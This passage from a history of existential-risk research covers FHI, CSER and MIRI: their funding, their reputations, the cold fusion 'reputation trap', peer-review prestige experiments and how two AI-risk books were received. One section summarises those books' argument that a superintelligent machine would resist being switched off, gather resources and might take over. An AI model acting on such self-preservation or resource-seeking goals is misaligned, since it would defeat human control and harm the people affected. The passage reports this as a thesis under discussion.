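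The mix of views among the book's contributors recommends it better than unanimous alarm would have. It shows that scholars could contribute without accepting the most worrying conclusions, which made contributing much less risky. But it also limits what readers should infer from the list of contributors, as Karnofsky had found with the speakers at MIRI's conferences.

### Showing that progress was possible

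One talk on the last day of the conference made a better case than the gathering itself that there was useful work for these people to do. Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, who all worked with FHI, discussed what happens when scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their main example was the fear that a particle accelerator might create something able to destroy the planet.

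Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the scientists' argument is sound. The probability of the disaster is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The scientists usually report only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if their argument is right. Suppose, for illustration, that they put it at one in a billion, that one in a thousand arguments of this quality contains a serious mistake, and that the probability of disaster would be one in a thousand if this argument were one of them. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, about a thousand times larger than the reported figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. A separate argument for safety, which could hold even if the first one failed, would help much more.

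The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which somebody has to estimate, possibly with very little evidence. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the accelerator dangerous, and the true probability might still be almost zero. Even so, the formula shows where the uncertainty lies, and it applies to any claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible. According to Sandberg, the work showed that earlier analyses of accelerator risks were somewhat flawed and suggested how to make later ones more secure. It appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research*, so FHI had a result that people outside philosophy could use.

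### Handing the subject on

The day after the conference, FHI tried to bring the subject to policymakers by taking part in a workshop with a policy programme from another of Martin's Oxford institutes. Many people attended both events. *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), FHI's record of the workshop, includes a proposal for an international process to assess catastrophic risks from new biotechnologies.

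Other researchers then founded institutes. Baum, who had hoped in his review that the community around the book would stay together, co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. CSER followed in 2012, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, as its founding executive director. By 2025 the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction and the International Science Council had commissioned an introduction to the field, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), which includes a section on the field's history.

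FHI does not deserve all the credit for this. Baum's review lists earlier work by the philosopher John Leslie, by Posner and by Rees, whose book on whether humanity would survive the century came out two years before FHI opened. Sandberg concedes that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that outside associates often did most of the work of building the field. FHI contributed a meeting place for scattered people and a book with a respected publisher. It had moved on from enhancement, but it continued to study existential risk until it closed.

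### Who paid

Most of FHI's early money came from the Martin School. The main sums in Sandberg's history are:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, second major grant | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit | 2015 | $1.8m |
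| European Research Council | 2015 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. These shares total 100%, so they appear to leave out research grants such as those from the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute. They are best read as a guide to who funded FHI's operations from year to year.

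FHI also relied more on donors at certain times than it did over the whole period. In its annual report for 2008–09, FHI put donors' contributions at roughly £231,000, about half of that year's budget. A single philanthropist supplied £161,000 of it. Half of FHI's budget therefore came from a handful of people, as nearly all of MIRI's did. The donors' share over the whole period is lower because the second Martin grant and Amlin's money came later.

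Amlin paid FHI to study the computer models of catastrophes that insurers use. Insurers tend to rely on the same few models, and Amlin wanted to know whether a mistake in one of them could bring down many companies at once. FHI's team produced a scoring system for this danger in 2015. The research was useful and had some connection to FHI's interests, but Sandberg admits that it was not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute.

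FHI lacked unrestricted funding, money that an institute may spend on any work it chooses. *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2012 LessWrong post, draws on correspondence with FHI's staff to explain why such donations mattered while grants were uncertain. Bostrom's fame after *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on AI, made unrestricted donations easier to find.

FHI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell. FHI's income was about £1 million a year when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its first major grant, of £1.6 million. FHI planned to put £1 million of this into its unrestricted reserves, which held about £327,000. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes a second grant of up to £13.3 million, with £6 million up front and further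 money for recruiting staff. It was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, and more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given FHI in its first decade.

### Why they stayed

By 2018 FHI had rich supporters and a famous director, and could presumably have paid for its own offices. Its relations with the faculty were getting worse, and in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring. Senior staff discussed moving to an Oxford college or the physics department, and considered leaving the university. Ough reports that they were reluctant to leave because they valued their association with Oxford.

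In his 2018 poem "FHI at Oxford", Bostrom gave his reasons for basing the institute there. He begins by complaining that the university is a "big creaky wheel" that takes a thousand years to turn and has a thousand rules to prevent change. But he says a place that inefficient also has corners where odd things can grow unnoticed. He calls FHI a "misfit prodigy", a tweedy don by day and a superhero by night, and asks why it should not live in Oxford, where the superheroes' costumes blend in with the academic gowns and "our unusual proclivities / are shielded from ridicule".

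The joke contains a serious argument about credibility. People expect Oxford dons to be eccentric, so a don who worries about hostile superintelligence may seem no stranger than a colleague who has spent forty years on a lost Greek treatise. The same worry is more likely to sound like a crank's obsession when it comes from someone without a university post. An Oxford post does not improve the argument, but it may help the speaker get through the first few minutes, when listeners decide whether to keep listening.

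This protection matters most while a subject is still disreputable. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg says has been very successful as an independent organisation. By then governments and companies were asking for advice about AI, and the team had a record to show them. FHI's remaining researchers worked on stranger questions, such as the physical limits of what future civilisations could achieve, and had more reason to want an Oxford affiliation.

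## The case for founding with senior scientists: CSER

FHI's researchers had the protection of Oxford's name while they earned their own reputations. Huw Price and Martin Rees already had reputations when they founded CSER with Jaan Tallinn, and they intended from the start to use them to support existential-risk research.

### From a taxi to a centre

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, writes that he knew the idea but had never met anyone in the software business who found it so pressing. Price was about to take up his chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College, who had long warned about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology. Price thought he could be "a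 kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity.

By the spring of 2012 they were planning a centre. Price remarked to Rees that some of its subjects had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might not be getting the attention they deserved. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls that from then on the founders saw CSER as a possible "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to nudge neglected subjects towards respectability. Researchers could then find out which needed work and which they could safely leave alone.

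The University of Cambridge announced the plan on 25 November 2012, when CSER had no premises and no long-term funding. In the announcement, Price asked what better place than Cambridge there could be to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". He also explained the danger from AI with a simple comparison. Gorillas are dying out, he said, because people control their environment for human purposes, without anyone needing to hate them.

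Price did not claim to be an expert on AI. He wrote in 2013 that he had seen no strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi, but also no compelling reason to expect humanity to come safely through the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Rees is an astronomer. Their advisers included the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the economist Partha Dasgupta, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers, none of whom worked mainly on AI.

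After CSER's first public lecture, Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* counted 26 scientists among the centre's supporters and called their calibre "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken". The founders had presumably hoped for this response. But a famous scientist gives up very little by joining an advisory board, and an eminent cosmologist's support is weak evidence about what machines will do.

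### Why FHI and MIRI helped

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was still managing FHI when he became CSER's acting manager. His 2013 progress report for supporters, *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, gives three reasons why FHI considered the new centre the highest priority. Only one is the value of its research. The others are the "reputational boost" that a high-profile centre at Cambridge would give the field, and the effect that "academic heavy-hitters" like Price and Rees, who sat in the House of Lords, could have on policy and public opinion.

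FHI was helping a likely competitor, since both institutes would apply to the same few funders. Its staff must have expected to gain more from belonging to a respectable field than they would lose in grants. A second institute at Cambridge would make it harder for a sceptic to dismiss the one at Oxford as the result of an unusual philosopher meeting an unusual donor.

Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI also gave CSER advice and offered to direct some of MIRI's volunteers to work for it. CSER had the most eminent founders of the three institutes, but it started with help from the other two, including a manager on loan from FHI.

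### The reputation trap

Price explained the reasoning behind the counterweight most fully in essays about cold fusion. In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, had given off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that nuclei were fusing at around room temperature. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most failed. Within months, according to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price 2026), scientists had come to regard the claims as disreputable as well as false.

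Scientists can return to a false claim when somebody produces new evidence, but a disreputable claim can be caught in what Price calls a reputation trap. Anyone who examines it with an open mind risks acquiring its reputation, so careful researchers stay away. The people who carry on are disreputable by association, so nobody reads their results. Asked why they ignore research on cold fusion, for example, scientists will answer that it is pseudoscience, and that everybody knows this because the experiments failed in 1989. New evidence can never change that verdict if scientists treat the verdict as a reason to ignore new evidence.

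He considers reputation indispensable for quality control and doesn't want scientists to disregard it. When it misleads them, it usually only causes a delay. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for arguing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. They eventually won a Nobel Prize, but patients got better treatment later than they should have. If the two had been warning about a new route to a pandemic, the same delay might have killed millions of people.

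Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists should consider how much harm each possible mistake would do. An emergency room treats many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending home a patient who is having one could be fatal. A criminal court makes the opposite choice and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks scientists should handle warnings of catastrophe as the emergency room handles chest pain, and that the worse the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before they can safely ignore it.

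This amounts to a comparison of costs and benefits. Let p be the chance that a warning is correct, q the chance that investigating it would then prevent the harm, L the size of the harm and c the cost of investigating. The investigation is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c.

If p is one in 1,000, q is one in 100 and the harm is a million deaths, investigating saves ten lives on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $100 million, and few research projects cost that much.

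The ten lives are a benefit to the public, but the researcher who does the work bears the damage to their reputation. A young scientist may therefore reasonably refuse work that society ought to want done. People of Rees's standing risk less, as Frickel and Gross also supposed, so they should go first and make it safer for others to follow.

Price's own experience fits this reasoning. After he defended research on cold fusion in the magazine *Aeon* in 2015, some readers wondered what the article would do to his reputation, and even friends objected fiercely. A physicist later vetoed a version of it for an annual collection of Australian science writing. But Price kept his chair and in 2016 became academic director of another new research centre at Cambridge, whereas a postdoctoral physicist's career might have suffered more.

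### Neglected dangers and bad ideas

Scientists might come to ignore a sound warning for the reasons this argument gives, but they also ignore warnings because the warnings are unsound, and an outsider cannot easily tell which has happened. CSER's founders acknowledged this in their application for the grant that eventually established the centre, where they wrote that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have later proved right.

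Weighing costs and benefits does not solve the problem, because anyone can make the loss L enormous by predicting the end of the world. The result then depends on the probability p, and the reputation trap gives a reason to distrust nearly everyone who might estimate it. Mainstream scientists may give a low figure only because the subject has a bad reputation, while researchers in the field may give a high one because the doubters have left.

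Price suggested that a 5% chance that cold fusion is real would more than justify attention to it, and he urged sceptics to listen to qualified people closer to the evidence. The best of those he cites are 18 reviewers whom the US Department of Energy asked to assess the field in 2004. One found the evidence for nuclear reactions completely convincing, and about a third found it at least somewhat convincing. Their opinions are a fair reason to look further because the department chose them from outside the group who already believed in cold fusion.

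Sceptics also had reasons unrelated to reputation. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a reply to the *Aeon* essay on the blog Why Evolution Is True, deferred to the scientific consensus, which is the habit Price complains about. But it added that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce, an objection from physics that a theory about how scientists treat outcasts does not address.

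Price went well beyond asking for an investigation. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor, and expected cold fusion to become mainstream soon. Several critics bet against him at long odds. Price would win if, within three years, Rossi or another inventor, Robert Godes, produced evidence that a device was more likely than not to work. Three physicists judged the bets in 2019 and decided against Price.

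By then Price accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with a financial backer. Yet in 2022 he gave the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company, at least an 80% chance of being true, and invited readers to start from a progress diagram on the company's own website. He reasoned that the diagram must result from success, gross error or deception, and that error and deception were unlikely. In 2015 he had also thought that error and fraud were becoming less likely as explanations of Rossi's results. People who expect the mainstream to treat outcasts unfairly can easily become too generous in judging the outcasts' claims.

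Google provided a better test of whether the subject deserved another look. It spent about $10 million on new experiments by university teams, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. They had also learned useful things about metals that hold hydrogen, and they cautioned that they had not created the conditions in which cold fusion was supposed to happen. The judges of Price's bets were more willing than some of his opponents to say that the field deserved serious attention. One can therefore defend investigating cold fusion while rejecting the claim that it works, and that is enough for the case for CSER.

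Google's involvement also encouraged others to fund and study cold fusion. The European Union awarded about €4 million to a cold fusion project whose official description mentioned Google's work while admitting that this work had found no evidence of cold fusion. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said the *Nature* paper had prompted his team to start its own experiments. Price welcomes all this as a sign that the trap is weakening, but it also means that a famous name attracted money to a subject despite publishing a negative result. CSER's founders wanted to lend prestige to neglected subjects until researchers had sorted the real dangers from the rest, and that prestige may be hard to withdraw afterwards.

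The trap is harder to apply to AI than to cold fusion. A laboratory can load palladium with deuterium and measure the heat, but no experiment can show in advance whether people would survive a superintelligence. AI risk also lacked cold fusion's history of public failure. Most AI researchers had never investigated the danger, so they had no earlier rejection of it to reconsider. The trap does fit in one respect, since fear of looking foolish may well have kept some of them from investigating.

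CSER did study the sorting problem. One of the five parts of its first large grant concerned the culture of science, including the role of reputation. In 2017 the centre held a workshop at Trinity College where philosophers of science met people it called "mavericks", who described their work on the risks of nanotechnology and AI, on geoengineering and on cold fusion. The organisers asked whether science could create a protected "Maverick Room" for such people. Price's later proposals are more modest and would not help much in deciding which mavericks are right. He wants scientists to learn how reputation affects their judgment and to stop using words such as "crank" and "crackpot", which insult a person without answering the argument.

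### What the founders could not supply

One reader of the 2013 update found it a little strange that the founders did not give CSER at least some of their own money or time. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were doing so, but that setting up a centre takes far more work than outsiders imagine. Price and Rees were already finding advisers, meeting officials and funders, helping with applications and talking to the press. They could not give up their other positions, and would have lost much of the influence that made them valuable if they had. He thought they should make the connections he could not, while he handled the email and bureaucracy.

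Tallinn gave the seed money, which paid for lectures, workshops and grant-writing and bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI. A Cambridge centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities housed CSER. Tallinn even helped with the website, until Ó hÉigeartaigh decided this was a poor use of Tallinn's time. Tallinn was also supporting MIRI, FHI and other organisations, so CSER could not expect him to pay for everything, and it did not want him to. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a centre funded by respected academic funders would probably look more reputable than one funded by its own organisers.

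CSER's main attempt to get such money was a joint application with FHI to the European Research Council in January 2013. It proposed a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Price, Rees, Dasgupta and Nick Bostrom among its leaders. The bid passed the first two rounds and reviewers ranked it very highly, but the council did not fund it. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council was also unsuccessful.

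Ó hÉigeartaigh called the European bid a long shot because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. The bid almost certainly didn't fail because the applicants lacked eminence. Their names may have helped them reach the late stages, although a good proposal could have done that too. The council was at least somewhat open to the subject, since it funded FHI two years later.

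CSER secured its first large grant in 2015, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, for a project called "Managing Extreme Technological Risk". Its first postdoctoral researchers started that September, nearly three years after the university's announcement. CSER had famous advisers for most of that time, but it needed money for salaries before it could hire a research team. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) records that the research staff then grew from one to eight in a year.

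### A centre for many risks

The founders agreed that humanity was neglecting dangers from its own technology but disagreed about which was worst. Tallinn worried most about AI and Rees about biotechnology. Price also met a Cambridge zoologist who feared deadly designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. A centre for AI alone would have had little to offer the zoologist, so in 2013 Price described CSER's subject as catastrophic risks that are "our fault". He left out asteroids and volcanoes, which scientists already understood relatively well.

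The advisers broadened the work further. In interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh says Dasgupta and another adviser, Bill Sutherland, guided CSER on the loss of animal and plant species. He associates concern about losing control of AI with Price, Tallinn and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Early staff included specialists in biological risks and in decision theory for advanced AI. One researcher was developing a classification of catastrophe scenarios, and another worked on horizon-scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new dangers.

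By 2022 the centre no longer kept even to its original boundary. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists 24 publications from 2022, including prominent papers on extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. The centre was also advising governments and international bodies on pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

This breadth let people join without accepting one another's fears, as FHI's book on global catastrophic risks had. A climate scientist at CSER did not need an opinion about superintelligence. The disadvantage, which Bostrom had worried about, was that money and attention would go to risks that existing disciplines already knew how to study. His worry applies only in part, because nuclear war and pandemics are serious risks. But AI, the subject of the conversation in the taxi, became one topic among several. CSER also helped set up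 a separate institute for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Price led from 2016 to 2021.

### After the founders

Price has since retired from his Cambridge chair, and Rees has retired as Astronomer Royal, an honorary post whose holder advises the monarch on astronomy. In July 2025 the King approved Michele Dougherty, a space physicist at Imperial College London, as Rees's successor, according to the UK Government's *First woman appointed as new Astronomer Royal* (2025). The post was useful to CSER because Rees held it, so that connection ended when he retired.

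The centre has also had difficulty keeping a director. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $1 million in 2023, and its support allowed CSER to offer a five-year post that it could not otherwise have filled. Matthew Connelly took the post in July 2023, but by late 2024 he was leaving for Columbia University. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* offered his successor one year at first, with the option of working part-time or on secondment. The university might make the post permanent if the centre's new master's course in global risk and resilience succeeded. The director would have to raise money and secure "longevity for the Centre within the University".

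S. M. Amadae, an expert on nuclear security, became director in 2025 and still holds the post, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*. Amadae is also a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki, according to a University of Cambridge events page. The centre's recent work includes a free textbook on nuclear weapons, which Amadae developed with colleagues at both universities. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes the textbook.

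CSER now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in 2023 and which also includes the Leverhulme Centre. CSER's *About us* lists a full-time team of fourteen. The centre still depends on gifts and grants. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* records more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, and CSER's *Support us* says none of its work would be possible without donors.

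Teaching may give CSER a more secure place in the university. The University of Cambridge's 2026 job notice, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, describes the master's course as popular and advertises for another lecturer, though again on a fixed-term contract. A course that attracts students gives Cambridge a reason to keep the centre regardless of who founded it.

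## Does prestige win a hearing that arguments alone do not?

CSER's founders expected distinguished names to make people readier to consider a neglected danger. A clean test would be to send the same paper on human extinction to similar readers under different authors' names and compare their judgments. Researchers have run similar experiments on other subjects in peer review, where journals and conferences ask other scholars to judge a paper before accepting it.

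### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's name affects reviewers. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, a junior colleague at Chapman University. By the end of 2021, Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The text was otherwise the same, and no draft was online for reviewers to find.

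The main results come from 313 reports by reviewers whose invitations did not name an author, so the author's identity could not have affected who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

In another part of the experiment, researchers were more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, the laureate, as its author. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review it, compared with 30.7% when the invitation named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua, the novice. Naming Inoua did not measurably deter reviewers.

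Reviewers also rated the subject as more worth investigating when they saw Smith's name. Price and Rees hoped to do something very similar for existential risk. But finance is a respectable subject and Smith is an economist, so the experiment cannot show whether an astronomer's name would help a paper about hostile machines as much.

Researchers who agreed to review the paper knowing that Inoua had written it judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later. Their leniency offset part of his disadvantage, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. MIRI's early readers were similarly self-selected, which may be one reason it built a devoted following while most academics ignored it.

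It is sensible for a busy person to read a paper because a laureate wrote it, but accepting the paper for that reason is harder to defend, since the reviewer can check its contents.

### Famous people and famous universities

FHI's early standing came mostly from Oxford, but Huber and colleagues tested the effect of personal fame and kept the university the same. The evidence on the effect of a university's prestige is less consistent.

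*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a paper had an even chance with a reviewer who could not see its source, its chance with one who could would be about 62%, 61% or 68%, respectively. Part of the effect may come from how papers were matched to reviewers, because reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see affiliations favoured top institutions in their bids.

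The result for companies suggests that being outside a university is not always a disadvantage. Computer scientists know that leading companies do excellent research, but they had no such reason to think well of MIRI.

An older experiment at the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, suggests the same. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who could or could not see the authors' identities. Authors at the best and worst institutions did about as well whether or not reviewers knew who they were, but authors outside academia did better when reviewers knew. Some of them may have worked for central banks or other bodies that economists respect.

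Peters and Ceci tested the effect of prestige by taking twelve published papers by researchers at prestigious institutions and resubmitting them to the same journals under invented names and affiliations, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Three journals noticed. The other nine sent the papers to reviewers, who rejected eight, often for serious flaws in method. The result is hard to interpret because reviewers disagree so much that the journals might have rejected some of those papers a second time even under their original names.

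UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a more recent experiment at a psychology conference, in which the variation between reviewers was by far the largest effect measured, whether or not they could see authors' names. Information Matters' *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022) describes another study, in which reviewers disagreed more when they could not see who had written a paper. Names may therefore help reviewers agree, although they could be agreeing about the name rather than the paper.

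The best evidence against a large effect of university prestige comes from Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate a short summary of a paper, and varied only the university it came from. Ratings were almost the same whether the summary came from a lesser American university or a famous one. Any real effect was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

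But these scientists had agreed to read the summary carefully, and their answers had no consequences. Nielsen and colleagues point out that scientists may discard work from obscure places without reading even the summary. An institute seeking a hearing worries most about whether its work will be read at all. Huber and colleagues measured something close to this when they counted accepted invitations, and the acceptance rate was ten percentage points higher for the laureate than for the novice.

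This evidence suggests that an eminent founder helps an institute more than a university affiliation does, which favours CSER's approach over FHI's. It also suggests that MIRI was worst off with academic reviewers, but the institutes also needed other audiences.

### Oxford and LessWrong, 2008 to 2010

Sotala's comparison of FHI and MIRI covers some of the other audiences. The main entries in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* are:

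| | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 |
| Citations to them | 59, of which 39 to one article | 1 |
| Chapters in academic books | 34 | not counted |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | about 100 | not counted, but far fewer |
| Groups and events advised on policy | 23 | none listed |
| Visitors to LessWrong | helped to start the site | over a million |
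| Income | about $711,000 (October 2008 to October 2009) | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) |

The two institutes were about the same size, since Bostrom and Sandberg were FHI's only research staff for half of the period. Sotala judged FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", though he noted that FHI was less focused on AI.

Oxford's name did not win FHI many academic readers. FHI's 21 articles other than the one on cognitive enhancement had 20 citations between them, or about one each. Some were very new, though, so scholars had had little time to cite them.

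FHI was much better at getting invitations. Its researchers appeared on the BBC, in *Time*, and on radio in Slovenia and Kenya. They advised Britain's Home Office, the Singapore prime minister's office and a US intelligence research agency. A radio producer looking for someone to discuss human extinction has little time to find a guest and no way to check the guest's theories, so it helps that an Oxford academic is easy to defend as a choice if the interview goes badly.

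MIRI's million visitors were a different audience. Nobody had to invite them or approve what they read, and the figure includes people who left after ten seconds as well as those who finished all of Yudkowsky's essays. Citations are much rarer because another scholar has to use the work publicly.

One commenter on the comparison also said that people can cite an academic paper "and be taken seriously", whereas a philosopher persuaded by Yudkowsky's essays would have found it awkward to cite a blog, and even more awkward to cite a Harry Potter story. MIRI's arguments could therefore spread widely among readers and still rarely appear in the journals where other academics would look for them.

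These figures do not isolate the effect of prestige, since FHI's staff also wrote and spoke far more for academic audiences. If MIRI had put the same effort into journals, it might have earned more than one citation even without help from a famous university.

### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) offer another comparison, because their central arguments are closely related. Both hold that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have goals that no human would share. Whatever its final goal, it would want to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task. A machine whose only goal was to solve a hard mathematical problem might turn the whole planet into computer hardware. Both books argue that it is very difficult to give a machine goals that avoid this.

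Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its advertisement for the book quotes praise from Bill Gates, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Martin Rees, who wrote that readers inclined to dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction "may think again". The book sold well for a dense work of philosophy. It was 17th on The New York Times' list of science best-sellers for August 2014, and Amazon ranked it 1,284th among all books in September. Elon Musk recommended it in August and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

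Reviewers were cautious but respectful. The Economist's reviewer thought Bostrom had to spend much of the book on speculation, but still found the book valuable. The Guardian's reviewer recalled that people had wrongly expected machines to overtake human intelligence in the 1960s, but advised readers not to rule it out.

Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Many AI researchers, however, doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI's staff published regularly at AI conferences. An Oxford professor's best-seller could persuade donors that the problem was serious, but specialists wanted technical work they could judge for themselves.

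### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares, who had no university posts, wrote for the general public as part of MIRI's turn from research to public warning. Commercial publishers released their book in September 2025 (Little, Brown in the United States and Penguin in Britain), and it reached The New York Times' best-seller lists for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and electronic nonfiction. Those lists cover a much larger market than the list for science books, so the rankings do not show which book sold more copies.

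Critics disagreed sharply about the book. The Guardian made it book of the day, and The New Yorker listed it among the best books of the year so far. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that its authors were sincere but had failed to make a scientific case.

The Japanese essayist yomoyomo (2026) writes in *触媒としての人工知能* that he expected to dislike the book because he thinks of AI as a normal technology. He was most interested in Becker's suggestion that a superintelligence hungry for power and resources is a billionaire's ambition projected onto a machine. Even so, he thought readers should not dismiss the book's argument out of hand. The book had given a sceptic reason to examine its argument, even though its authors had little academic standing.

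Other people supplied some of the standing that Yudkowsky and Soares lacked. Penguin, the British publisher of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes them as "pioneering researchers". Datta (2026), an Indian reviewer, says they have "serious credentials" and refers to "Dr Soares", although Soares's degree is a bachelor's. Some readers may therefore have trusted the book partly because of a doctorate that Soares does not have.

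### What an endorsement is worth

MIRI also sought prestigious supporters by sending the manuscript to well-known people before publication, and many agreed to praise it. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI announcement, lists the Nobel-winning economist and former head of the US central bank Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and several former national security officials. Church had been an early adviser to CSER, and Huw Price also endorsed the book.

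Soares's aim was much like Price and Rees's for CSER. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, he hoped that if public figures simply started talking about the danger, people would stop feeling they had to discuss it in hushed tones.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about how much the endorsements proved. One called them filtered evidence, because MIRI would publish the praise and leave out the refusals. Another replied that employers learn something from job references even though applicants choose their referees. The objector answered that an applicant can choose from only a few former managers, who know the applicant's work, whereas an author can approach hundreds of famous people who know little about the subject.

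The number of people approached makes a large difference. Suppose that each recipient has a probability p of praising the book even if its argument is wrong. If n people receive a copy, the chance of getting at least one endorsement is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each recipient had a 3% chance of endorsing the book, sending ten copies would produce at least one endorsement about 26% of the time, and sending a hundred would do so about 95% of the time. A MIRI employee replied that the team had not sent out that many. The employee said the team had mostly picked people whose support would be useful, without knowing whether they would like the book, and had personally expected Bernanke, Church and Schneier to disagree with it. The employee also admitted that some recipients had never answered and might have disliked what they read.

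This makes the endorsements more impressive than ordinary blurbs, but several fall well short of agreeing with the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction but thought the proposals still deserved serious consideration. Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, wrote that readers did not have to accept the book's predictions to find it thought-provoking.

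Endorsements like these help a book get a hearing without supporting its conclusion. One reader said that the title made people want to check whether cranks had written the book, and that praise from well-known people who were not cranks was one of the quickest ways to find out. Bernanke is not an authority on machine intelligence, but a stranger who sees his endorsement learns that a careful person read the book and was willing to recommend it publicly.

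MIRI had shown the manuscript to members of Congress, officials and their staff, but in 2025 many who praised it in private still would not comment in public.

### How much did Bostrom's post matter?

The two books differ in more than their institutes' standing. The 2025 book makes a stronger claim and has a blunter title, and AI had changed enormously since 2014. Without these other differences, the books' reception would suggest that an Oxford post earns politer reviews but is not necessary for a large readership.

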